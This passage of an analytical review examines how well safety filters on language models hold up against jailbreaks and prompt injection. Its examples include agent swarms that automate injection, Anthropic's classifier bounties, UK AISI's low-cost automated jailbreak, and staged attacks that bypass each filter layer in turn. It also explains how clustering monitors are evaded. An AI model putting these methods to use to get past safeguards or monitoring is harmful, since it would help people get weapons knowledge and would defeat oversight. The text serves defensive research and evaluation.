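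Most of the ten methods had also been designed to beat a model with no filter. The study is therefore a static test of the filters, even though some of the methods adapt to the model. It supports the narrower conclusion that someone who copies a published jailbreak will probably fail against a chatbot with a good filter. This still matters in practice, because such attackers are probably far more common than the kind Nasr and colleagues studied, who keep changing the attack until it works.

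### Longer attacks in 2026

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how long defences last by putting three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's system prompt and having a second model try to extract them. The attacking model made ten attempts per round and then received feedback on which had come closest. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend the company's product several times in the paper.

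After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, the undefended model had leaked everything. None of the defences had failed completely, but every one that relied on the model's behaviour or on filtering the input had begun to leak. Each leaked secret scored 0.3 points and other parts of the prompt scored less, and the worst of these defences had already reached a score of 0.7. The team then continued until a defence reached 0.9, the value of all three secrets together.

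| Defence | Rounds until it failed | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking of instructions, stated in the prompt | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules repeated at the end of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the order might change in a repeat test. The failures were sudden, with the score staying near zero for most of the run and then jumping in a single round. A developer who ran only a short test would have had no warning. Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt, for example, had scored only 0.05 after 25 rounds.

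One measure allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts. A few lines of ordinary program code compared each answer with the system prompt and blocked any answer that contained any of the prompt's text. Attackers cannot persuade such code to make an exception, and it has only a short list of things to check for, whereas an input filter has to cover every way of asking.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, though, because the team's scoring program also searched for exact text from the prompt, which is much the same thing that the filter had already removed. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it into a code, both the filter and the scoring program would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which is safer than relying on any filter. Exact matching also can't work for most harmful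 content, since nobody can list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon.

When the team combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1 and the scoring program detected no complete secret. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, and suggests that several imperfect layers may last much longer than any single layer.

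*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) introduces a benchmark of 21 scenarios that compares an attacker's first message with a longer attack. The attacker is a language model that sees each reply and changes its approach, while the model under attack treats every message as new. The first message succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases, but with 15 rounds, attackers succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0%.

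Persistence alone could explain much of this difference. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 of them would give

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%.

The benchmark shows that a test with one message understates the risk, but these figures don't show how much the attackers gained by learning from the replies. They did gain from variety, as three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

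Average scores also hid large differences between the models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equal. Yet in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4, and an attacker who can choose the task will choose one like that. There were few attempts per scenario, so the true rate for Opus could be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but even 36% is well above its average.

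### Swarms of attacking agents

Newer models resist most older attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed injections stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had written in a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That result comes from replaying the contest's attacks on newer models, so it too is partly a static test.

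The Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker to see whether the problem had gone away. It consists of 16 agents in eight teams, each of which starts with a different strategy. The agents try injections, share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Together they get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the target model uses a particular tool unrelated to the user's request, for example to record a blood pressure reading when the user asked it to book a lesson.

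The table gives attack success rates for two attacking models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the weaker of the two.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
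| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from an older attacker, but only about two-thirds of the attacks from one as capable as itself at the full budget. That was still far more than any other model in the test resisted, so training has clearly improved. But a developer who had tested it only with the older attacker would have missed the weakness, and doubling the number of tries more than doubled the stronger attacker's success rate.

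Argon was the better attacker partly because its agents checked each other's results more often and converged on promising ideas sooner. It was also better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task, the same disguise that got past detectors in 2025. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models good at finding software flaws are also good at prompt injection. But they compared only five attacking models, and the pattern depends mostly on Argon, which was far ahead of the others at both.

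Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. For prompt injection, this is now true only in a weak sense. People designed the swarm and let it build up a collection of strategies on an older Gemini model, but it then adapted to each new model and scenario without their help. Such attacks now mostly need computing power rather than a specialist's time, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability is falling quickly.

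These success rates are higher than an attacker would see against a finished product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off all the safeguards outside the Gemini models and their attacks requested harmless actions. A model's only reason to refuse was that the user hadn't asked for those actions. The researchers defend using harmless actions by arguing that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful result. An attacker could hold someone's data to ransom, for example, by listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are all routine actions.

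The researchers also ran a smaller test with the safeguards switched on, using the harmful goals from AgentDojo. The attacker, a version of the swarm running on the open-weight model GLM-5.3, had only 25 tries per scenario against Gemini 3.6 Flash. It succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, while an attack program that anyone can download succeeded in 2. Attacks on the same Gemini model without its outside safeguards had succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios, but that attacker was much stronger and had many more tries and an easier goal, so the difference can't be attributed to the safeguards alone.

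## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: how much a strong filter costs to break

In retests, attackers who adapted got past most published defences, but these results give little idea of how much effort it takes to beat a filter in commercial use, where attackers see only the answers and can lose their accounts. Some of the best public figures concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions and has published how many hours and attempts they needed.

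### A filter trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that names content to block, such as ways to purify restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as high-school chemistry. A language model with no refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. Other programs then translate and reword these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team used the results to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier estimates at each token whether the whole answer will be harmful.

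If Anthropic learns of a new danger, it can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the filter. The allowed categories keep the filter from flagging all chemistry. But the examples are mostly variations on known techniques, so Anthropic needed people to test the filter against new techniques.

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bounty programme. Participants had ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent a total of about 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten questions answered, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed at first to have succeeded, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The programme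 paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for any company's product. A filter that blocks so much should be harder to get past than a usable one.

The team then trained a version with smaller classifiers, more allowed categories and new thresholds. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase Anthropic says was not statistically significant. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the jailbreaks were designed to get past classifiers, but none changed in response to what this version blocked.

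In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

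The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone planning a weapon would have to judge that alone or test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and it would normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. But a real attacker could take longer than a week. The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, about 11 hours per person, and the winner needed only a small part of that total.

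### Reading the answer together with the request

Later testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. Attackers broke requests into harmless-looking pieces or had the model disguise its answers, sometimes so well that nobody could understand the answer without the request. An output classifier that sees only the answer is unlikely to catch this. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which sees the request and the answer together. It was harder to bypass but needed more computation.

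To save computation, they put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic. The smaller one can afford many false alarms because it only asks for another check and doesn't refuse anything itself. Let the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic be 1. If the smaller classifier costs a third as much and passes on 10% of the traffic, the total is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

About 77% of that goes on the smaller classifier, so the next saving had to come from there. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, which gives

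0 + 0.055 × 1 ≈ 0.055.

That is about an eighth of the earlier cost, in line with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe's score for token t is zₜ = w · aₜ + b, where aₜ holds Claude's activations, and σ turns a score into a probability. In training, the probe first averages the scores of the last 16 tokens:

p(harmful) = σ((zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16).

Suppose that 15 tokens in a harmless answer score −4 and one scores 8. The token that scores 8 would give a probability of harm above 99.9% on its own, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives about 4%. A passage that explains something dangerous should score high on many tokens in a row, so its average stays high.

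Averaging matters because a single alarm can stop an answer, and an answer contains many tokens. If one harmless token in 10,000 produced a false alarm, the filter would interrupt nearly 10% of 1,000-token answers. Averaging over far more than 16 tokens also worked less well, perhaps because it dilutes short harmful passages. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives the newest tokens the most weight, since this requires storing only one number.

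Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score ordinary openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. Training then concentrates on the tokens with the highest averaged scores, and heavily penalises high scores in harmless answers.

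On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. That is plausible, but this test can't confirm it because the attackers weren't trying to fool a probe.

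*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a later test of a different probe, with the same limitation. The test replayed successful attacks recorded from an automated red-teaming agent from Gray Swan, so the agent had no chance to adapt to the probe. Before monitoring, 77 of 88 harmful behaviours had at least one successful attack that went unflagged. The probe reduced this to 16.

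### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic had people attack each design during development. Cunningham and colleagues record a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The hours in the table are the attackers' own estimates.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | Time to find | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
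|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 27 hours (average of four universal jailbreaks) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 33 hours (average) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 30 hours | 3.5 | 0.050% |

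These counts are too small to rank the later systems. If the final system were no better than the first, we would expect between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. There is somewhat better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the first. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and raised the top bounty to $35,000 during testing.

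The discovery times are also hard to compare. The 100 hours for the exchange classifier describe one attack, while the average for the two-stage system includes attacks that answered only some of the questions. Still, a skilled person seems to need about a working week or more to find a serious weakness. These figures exclude the hours of people who found nothing. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system alone and found one vulnerability.

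The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final system. But in the newer measurements the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

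No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system or the final one. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore measured what its participants could do in the time they were willing to work for a prize of up to $35,000. A government or a well-funded group could hire better attackers and have them work for longer.

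### What the attacker loses in the answer

A filter also protects if the ways past it make the model worse at the task. In the science test, two jailbreaks cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The loss is larger than it looks, because guessing among four choices already gives 25%. If Claude can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives about 66% without a jailbreak, 32% under the milder one and 10% under the harsher one. By this rough estimate, the milder jailbreak removed about half of the questions Claude could answer without guessing, and the harsher one removed about 85%. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough stand-in for planning a weapon, though, because one wrong quantity can ruin a long procedure and a novice may not notice the error.

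Sharma and colleagues make a related argument about projects with many steps. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a project is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

They present this calculation as an illustration, since real steps are not independent or equally hard. An attacker could also retry a failed question, use a partial answer or look the information up elsewhere. The calculation no longer applies once someone has a universal jailbreak, because the same method works at nearly every step.

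### An automated attack for $330

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack's only feedback is whether the filter blocked each attempt. It beat the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about 660,000 queries, which cost $330, and OpenAI's input filter for biology on GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries, which cost $210.

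Earlier automated attacks mostly relied on more detailed feedback than UK AISI's program, which received only a pass or block for each attempt. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that when government testers examined Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, the company gave them the classifiers' scores to speed up their search. UK AISI's program found a way through using 660,000 pass-or-block answers, which total about 80 kilobytes at one bit each.

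UK AISI then tried the jailbreaks on biology questions that the program had not used to develop them, and scored each answer by the specific technical details it contained. Claude's average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic extra prompting. GPT-5's rose from 0% to 75.6%. These averages exclude attempts that produced no answer. The best of 50 attempts at each question scored 80.4% for Claude with the extra prompting and 94.3% for GPT-5, though an attacker might not know which attempt was the best.

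Judging by the dates, the attack probably didn't target the final system in the table. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude's classifiers as they stood on 27 November 2025, and Anthropic began its month-long trial of the system with the probe on 1 December. We therefore don't know how well the probe would have resisted the attack. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because the attack program doesn't depend on one particular mistake and can search for another.

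The $330 also excludes most of the attack's cost. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it. They withheld some details from publication, and even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, six months of one person's work adds $75,000, more than 200 times the price of the queries. But this is mainly a one-time cost. If the method still works after the company retrains its filter, the next jailbreak again costs a few hundred dollars.

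Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop attackers with less skill and smaller budgets than UK AISI, and the result doesn't show that they fail against such attackers. UK AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans, a privilege no criminal has. Davies and colleagues expect that ordinary accounts would have lost access after repeated flags.

### What account bans could add

A rough calculation shows how much that exemption may have been worth. Assume that the filter flags half of the 660,000 queries and that the company closes an account after 50 flags. The attacker then needs

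330,000 ÷ 50 = 6,600 accounts.

At an assumed $20 each, they cost $132,000, or 400 times as much as the queries. The filter is the same one that took $330 to break, so the extra expense comes entirely from how the company responds to the flags.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumptions. An attacker who can get accounts for $1 each, perhaps because they are stolen, pays $6,600. If accounts cost $20 and the company closes them after five flags instead of 50, the attacker pays $1.32 million. But companies can't freely lower the limit, because innocent users get flagged too. A user who sends 20 requests a day, with 0.05% blocked, would reach 50 flags in about 14 years. A biologist who sends as many, with 5% blocked, would reach five flags in five days and 50 flags in 50 days. Banning users based only on their number of flags would therefore exclude scientists like this long before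 it affected most other customers.

### Watching many requests at once

Banning one account does little if the attacker spreads the work across thousands. UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts. The automated attack makes hundreds of thousands of related attempts, many of which the filter blocks, and this pattern could reveal what the attacker is doing even if no single query does. Spammers had the same problem when their computers sent so much mail that they ended up on blacklists.

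Monitoring of this kind also gives the developer more time. A filter has to act before the user sees the answer, while a monitor can take an hour and still stop a jailbreak search that takes longer. Monitoring helps much less once someone has found a universal jailbreak. Using one may take only a few queries, so somebody who buys or copies it leaves hardly any pattern to detect. An attacker who can practise on another system also avoids the monitor.

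Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, including Davies, tested one form of the idea in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026). Their monitor grouped similar requests from all users, and a second language model checked each group for attacks. The system then blocked later requests that resembled a flagged group. On 35 harmful requests, this cut the success rate of UK AISI's attack from 77% to 0%. The success rate of a different attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting its attempts, fell from 80% to 9%.

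The team then adapted both attacks to the monitor, and the attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the requests. An attacker could also cause the monitor to block innocent users, which might make it impractical to keep.

In some respects, the test was harder on the defender than real life would be. The monitor had only the text of the requests, whereas a company can also see when an account was opened, who pays for it and how often its requests set off the filter. In one of the main tests, the attacker knew the monitor's settings. The filter on single requests was a general-purpose OpenAI model with written instructions, rather than a classifier trained for the job like Anthropic's. The results are a reason not to rely on grouping requests by similarity alone, but they don't cover a monitor that combines this with account records, which is closer to what UK AISI recommended.

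Anthropic and OpenAI developed measures against UK AISI's attack before it was published, but neither the announcement nor the paper describes them in detail. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside the classifiers, so it doesn't rely on the filter alone.

### The classifiers on newer models

As Claude became more capable, Anthropic made its biology filter much stricter. The company judged that Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier.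 In the company's tests, these changes reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

Ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly get through. The filter still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, as well as some requests that are very probably harmless. The 0.05% refusal rate from the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for Fable 5. A developer can choose to block more when a successful attack would do more damage, and in this case biologists lost access to the best model for much of their work as a result.

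Fable 5.1 keeps the same biological safeguards, according to its September 2026 system card. With these and its other protections in place, Anthropic rates the risk that the model helps someone cause a catastrophe with a known type of chemical or biological weapon as low but "still not negligible". Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but it does so in the card's discussion of cybersecurity, for which it uses a separate filter.

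Failing to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that a filter is secure unless the search was long. Fable 5's public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, none of which produced a universal jailbreak, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older separate classifiers. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would have a better than even chance of finding none.

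The easiest way past a filter may be to find a place where it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Roughly 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to Claude through a setting meant for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so no reviewer saw them. Many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted help with a known type of weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of them. With that access, they would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the filter.

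## Stacked safeguards: when layers multiply an attacker's work and when they only add to it

For Anthropic's contractors, one setting switched off both the filter and the log. Two safeguards that can be disabled together are little better than one. Even layers that fail separately may add less protection than expected. How much they add depends largely on whether an attacker has to beat them all in one attempt or can beat them one at a time.

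### From trenches to computer networks

In the First World War, the French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points. They called this defence in depth. The idea later moved into engineering, as Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. The people responsible for the first plutonium reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, spoke of "lines of defense", which included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The last line was a device that would destroy the reactor to save its operators. The NRC (2016) quotes a 1957 government report, which reasoned that even if the reactor core were destroyed, the public would be safe unless two more lines of defence failed.

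By 2000 the American military was applying the phrase to its computers. A brochure from its Joint Staff compares a computer network to a medieval castle, whose builders put up more and stronger barriers and gave the defenders ways to fight back from behind them. The brochure warns that using the same method at every barrier may not work against varied attacks. The NSA, the US agency for codes and electronic spying, described an adversary who breaks one barrier and promptly meets another, "and then another, until the attack ends".

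A castle's walls add to an attacker's work but don't multiply it. An army that has taken the outer wall keeps it and starts on the next one, so if each wall takes a month, three walls take three months. That may be enough, because the defenders can spend those months shooting at the attackers and waiting for help. With a reactor's safeguards, the chances of failure multiply if the failures are unrelated. If the backup cooling fails in one emergency out of 100 and the containment building also fails in one out of 100, both fail in only one emergency out of 10,000.

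### Swiss cheese and deliberate attackers

The second calculation is behind the Swiss cheese model, a picture of accidents by the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The model owed a good deal to Reason's colleague John Wreathall, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020). Reason wanted to explain mistakes, and *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts blaming the nurse or surgeon who slipped up with examining the system they work in.

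In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) points out that the holes in this model open and close at random, which draws attention to chance instead of deliberate action. Perneger also asked 85 people who said they knew the model well, mostly from health-care quality and safety, how to make a system safer. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole, but only 32% chose adding a slice.

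Papers on AI safeguards often use "Swiss cheese" and "defence in depth" interchangeably. In the Swiss cheese model, an attack gets through when holes in every layer line up by chance, but someone attacking a chatbot looks for the holes, remembers where they are and lines them up on purpose. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance of a breach therefore works only under certain conditions.

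### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a harmful request has to get past an input filter, the model's refusal training and an output filter, and each stops 99% of attempts. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs a million tries on average. At one a minute, that takes nearly two years without a break.

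Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked each try. After about 100 tries, one gets past the input filter. The attacker keeps the part of the request that achieved this and changes the rest until the model answers, which takes about another 100, and then does the same for the output filter. The total is

100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries,

or five hours.

According to SarWiki's *Password Retry Counters*, an attacker could confirm a password on Tenex, an early operating system, one letter at a time by using a timing attack, which works out what a computer is doing from how long it takes. Guessing a whole password of eight lower-case letters takes 26⁸ ÷ 2 tries on average, or about 104 billion. Guessing it one letter at a time takes about 8 × 26 ÷ 2, or 104.

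Layers can also fail together. Filters that share training data or a base model will probably miss some of the same attacks. If each layer misses 1% of attacks, and every layer misses the same tenth of those, then at least 0.1% of attempts get through however many layers there are. The table shows the average number of tries an attacker needs in each case.

| Layers | Unrelated mistakes, attacker sees only the final result | Unrelated mistakes, attacker can tell which layer blocked | A tenth of misses shared, attacker sees only the final result |
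|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 925 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 999 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 | 1,000 |

When the layers miss the same attacks, the second layer makes an attack take about nine times as long, but the third and fourth add almost no protection. A developer would gain more by replacing one layer with a different kind of safeguard than by adding a fifth.

Extra filters also block more harmless requests. If three filters each block 0.05% of harmless requests, and rarely the same ones, together they block nearly 0.15%. A developer who can accept only 0.05% in total has to make each filter more lenient, so each of the three will be weaker than a single filter used alone.

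### The STACK study

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, June 2025) tested how much this matters in practice. The team, mostly from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, used parts that anyone can download to build a stack like those of commercial developers. One filter checked requests to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and another checked its answers.

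The test conditions favoured the defence. McKenzie and colleagues set each pair of filters to refuse 15% of a sample of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most products. They counted an attack as successful only if a grading model gave the answer top marks for being both specific and convincing. Most of their results come from ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse that have no innocent purpose.

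They first tried three published attacks that did not account for the filters. The table shows the share of ClearHarm requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model used for both filters | Persuasive rewording, 40 tries | Rewriting inside a template, 200 tries | Random changes to the text, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
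| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with a prompt | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with a prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model that the team had given instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which is the same model with extra training as a filter. Gemma 2 did less well on a broader set of harmful requests, many of which could have innocent uses, and persuasive rewording succeeded 12% of the time on that set.

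The team then tried a staged attack on the Gemma 2 filters, which finds a way past each layer separately and combines the results. The attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. McKenzie and colleagues report the same figure in the version they presented at AAAI, a leading AI conference, in 2026.

The computing for this attack cost about $1,000, not counting what the team calls the considerable cost of finding settings that worked. Each real filter took far more than 100 tries to get past. If each of the attack's 1,024 rounds compared 16 candidates on 16 requests, as the published settings suggest, one run against the input filter needed about 260,000 checks, and the team made 20 such runs. Even so, the attacker's total work was the sum of the work on each layer, not the product. The ways past the two filters also worked across many requests, so the attacker paid most of the cost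 only once.

The filters did give some protection. The 71% comes from the best of four combinations of bypasses. Even that combination succeeded less often than persuasive rewording did against the unguarded model, because the text that got past the filters also distracted the model from the question. The simple sum of 300 tries holds only if a bypass for one layer never interferes with the bypass for another, and here it sometimes did. When the team changed the guarded model or used the broader set of requests, the attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time in every case.

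### When the attacker practises elsewhere

An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a request can practise on a different stack. McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks on filters built on Qwen3, whose scores they could see, and then used those attacks against the Gemma 2 stack. They succeeded on 33% of requests and spent about $30 on computing. The attack took 40 tries per request on the target, few enough that the developer might not notice.

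The abstract presents this as evidence that an attack is possible with no access to the target, which slightly overstates the result. To save time, the team chose which bypasses to use by testing them against the target's individual filters, which a real attacker without that access couldn't do. The attack also wouldn't work against an output filter that checks an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's did, because the filter would process the harmful text before the text meant to mislead it.

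The same general approach worked on commercial models, though the team used different attacks for each layer. With Claude Opus 4's reasoning switched off, one jailbreak template got harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons. When another model reworded the questions, the team got answers to all of them. The team also got harmful answers about biological weapons from GPT-5. Both services revealed which layer had blocked a request. Anthropic's response identified the layer, and for GPT-5 the team could infer it from how the service treated successive requests. These tests came before Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. McKenzie and colleagues had avoided that design in their own stack because text that gets past the input filter might also get past the second filter.

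### What the developer can hide

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making every refusal look alike, whichever layer caused it. For example, when a filter blocks a request, the developer could have the main model write the refusal. Login pages do the same when they display "the username or password is wrong" without specifying which. The developer withholds only the result of each check, so the attacker may still know that there are three layers and how each one works.

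Response times can reveal the same information, since a request blocked by the first filter gets a response sooner than one blocked by the last. The team therefore suggests sending every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. This should add little computing as long as the filters block only a small share of traffic.

Neither measure stops an attacker from practising on other systems. To make that practice less useful, McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping the filters in a commercial product well apart from anything the public can use. They advise developers not to release the filter or a close relative of it as an open-weight model, or to offer it as a separate moderation service. They also recommend training the filter on private data or starting from a private base model, so that a bypass for a public filter is less likely to work on it.

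The fall from 71% to 33% gives only a rough idea of how much hiding the layers would help, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. Hiding them also hurts honest users. A biologist whose question sets off a filter by mistake would no longer learn whether to reword it or apply for wider access. That seems worth accepting for questions about weapons, where visible layers can cut an attacker's work from 1,000,000 tries to 300, but less so for a filter on swearing.

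### Removing the knowledge as well as blocking the answer

Two filters that read the same conversation are fairly similar layers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined two safeguards with much less in common. Because the models were open-weight, both safeguards had to be part of the model itself and survive retraining.

The first was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A program searched the data for documents containing at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. In the stricter version, the team dropped every such document, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless. This took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch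 and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about these subjects than an ordinary model and did about as well on others.

The second safeguard was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. Nasr and colleagues later broke this defence and others.

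Each safeguard was strong where the other was weak:

- **Retraining.** The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the team had removed. Earlier safeguards had given way within several hundred steps or fewer. Circuit breaking stopped working quickly even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.
- **Supplying the missing text.** When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even then.

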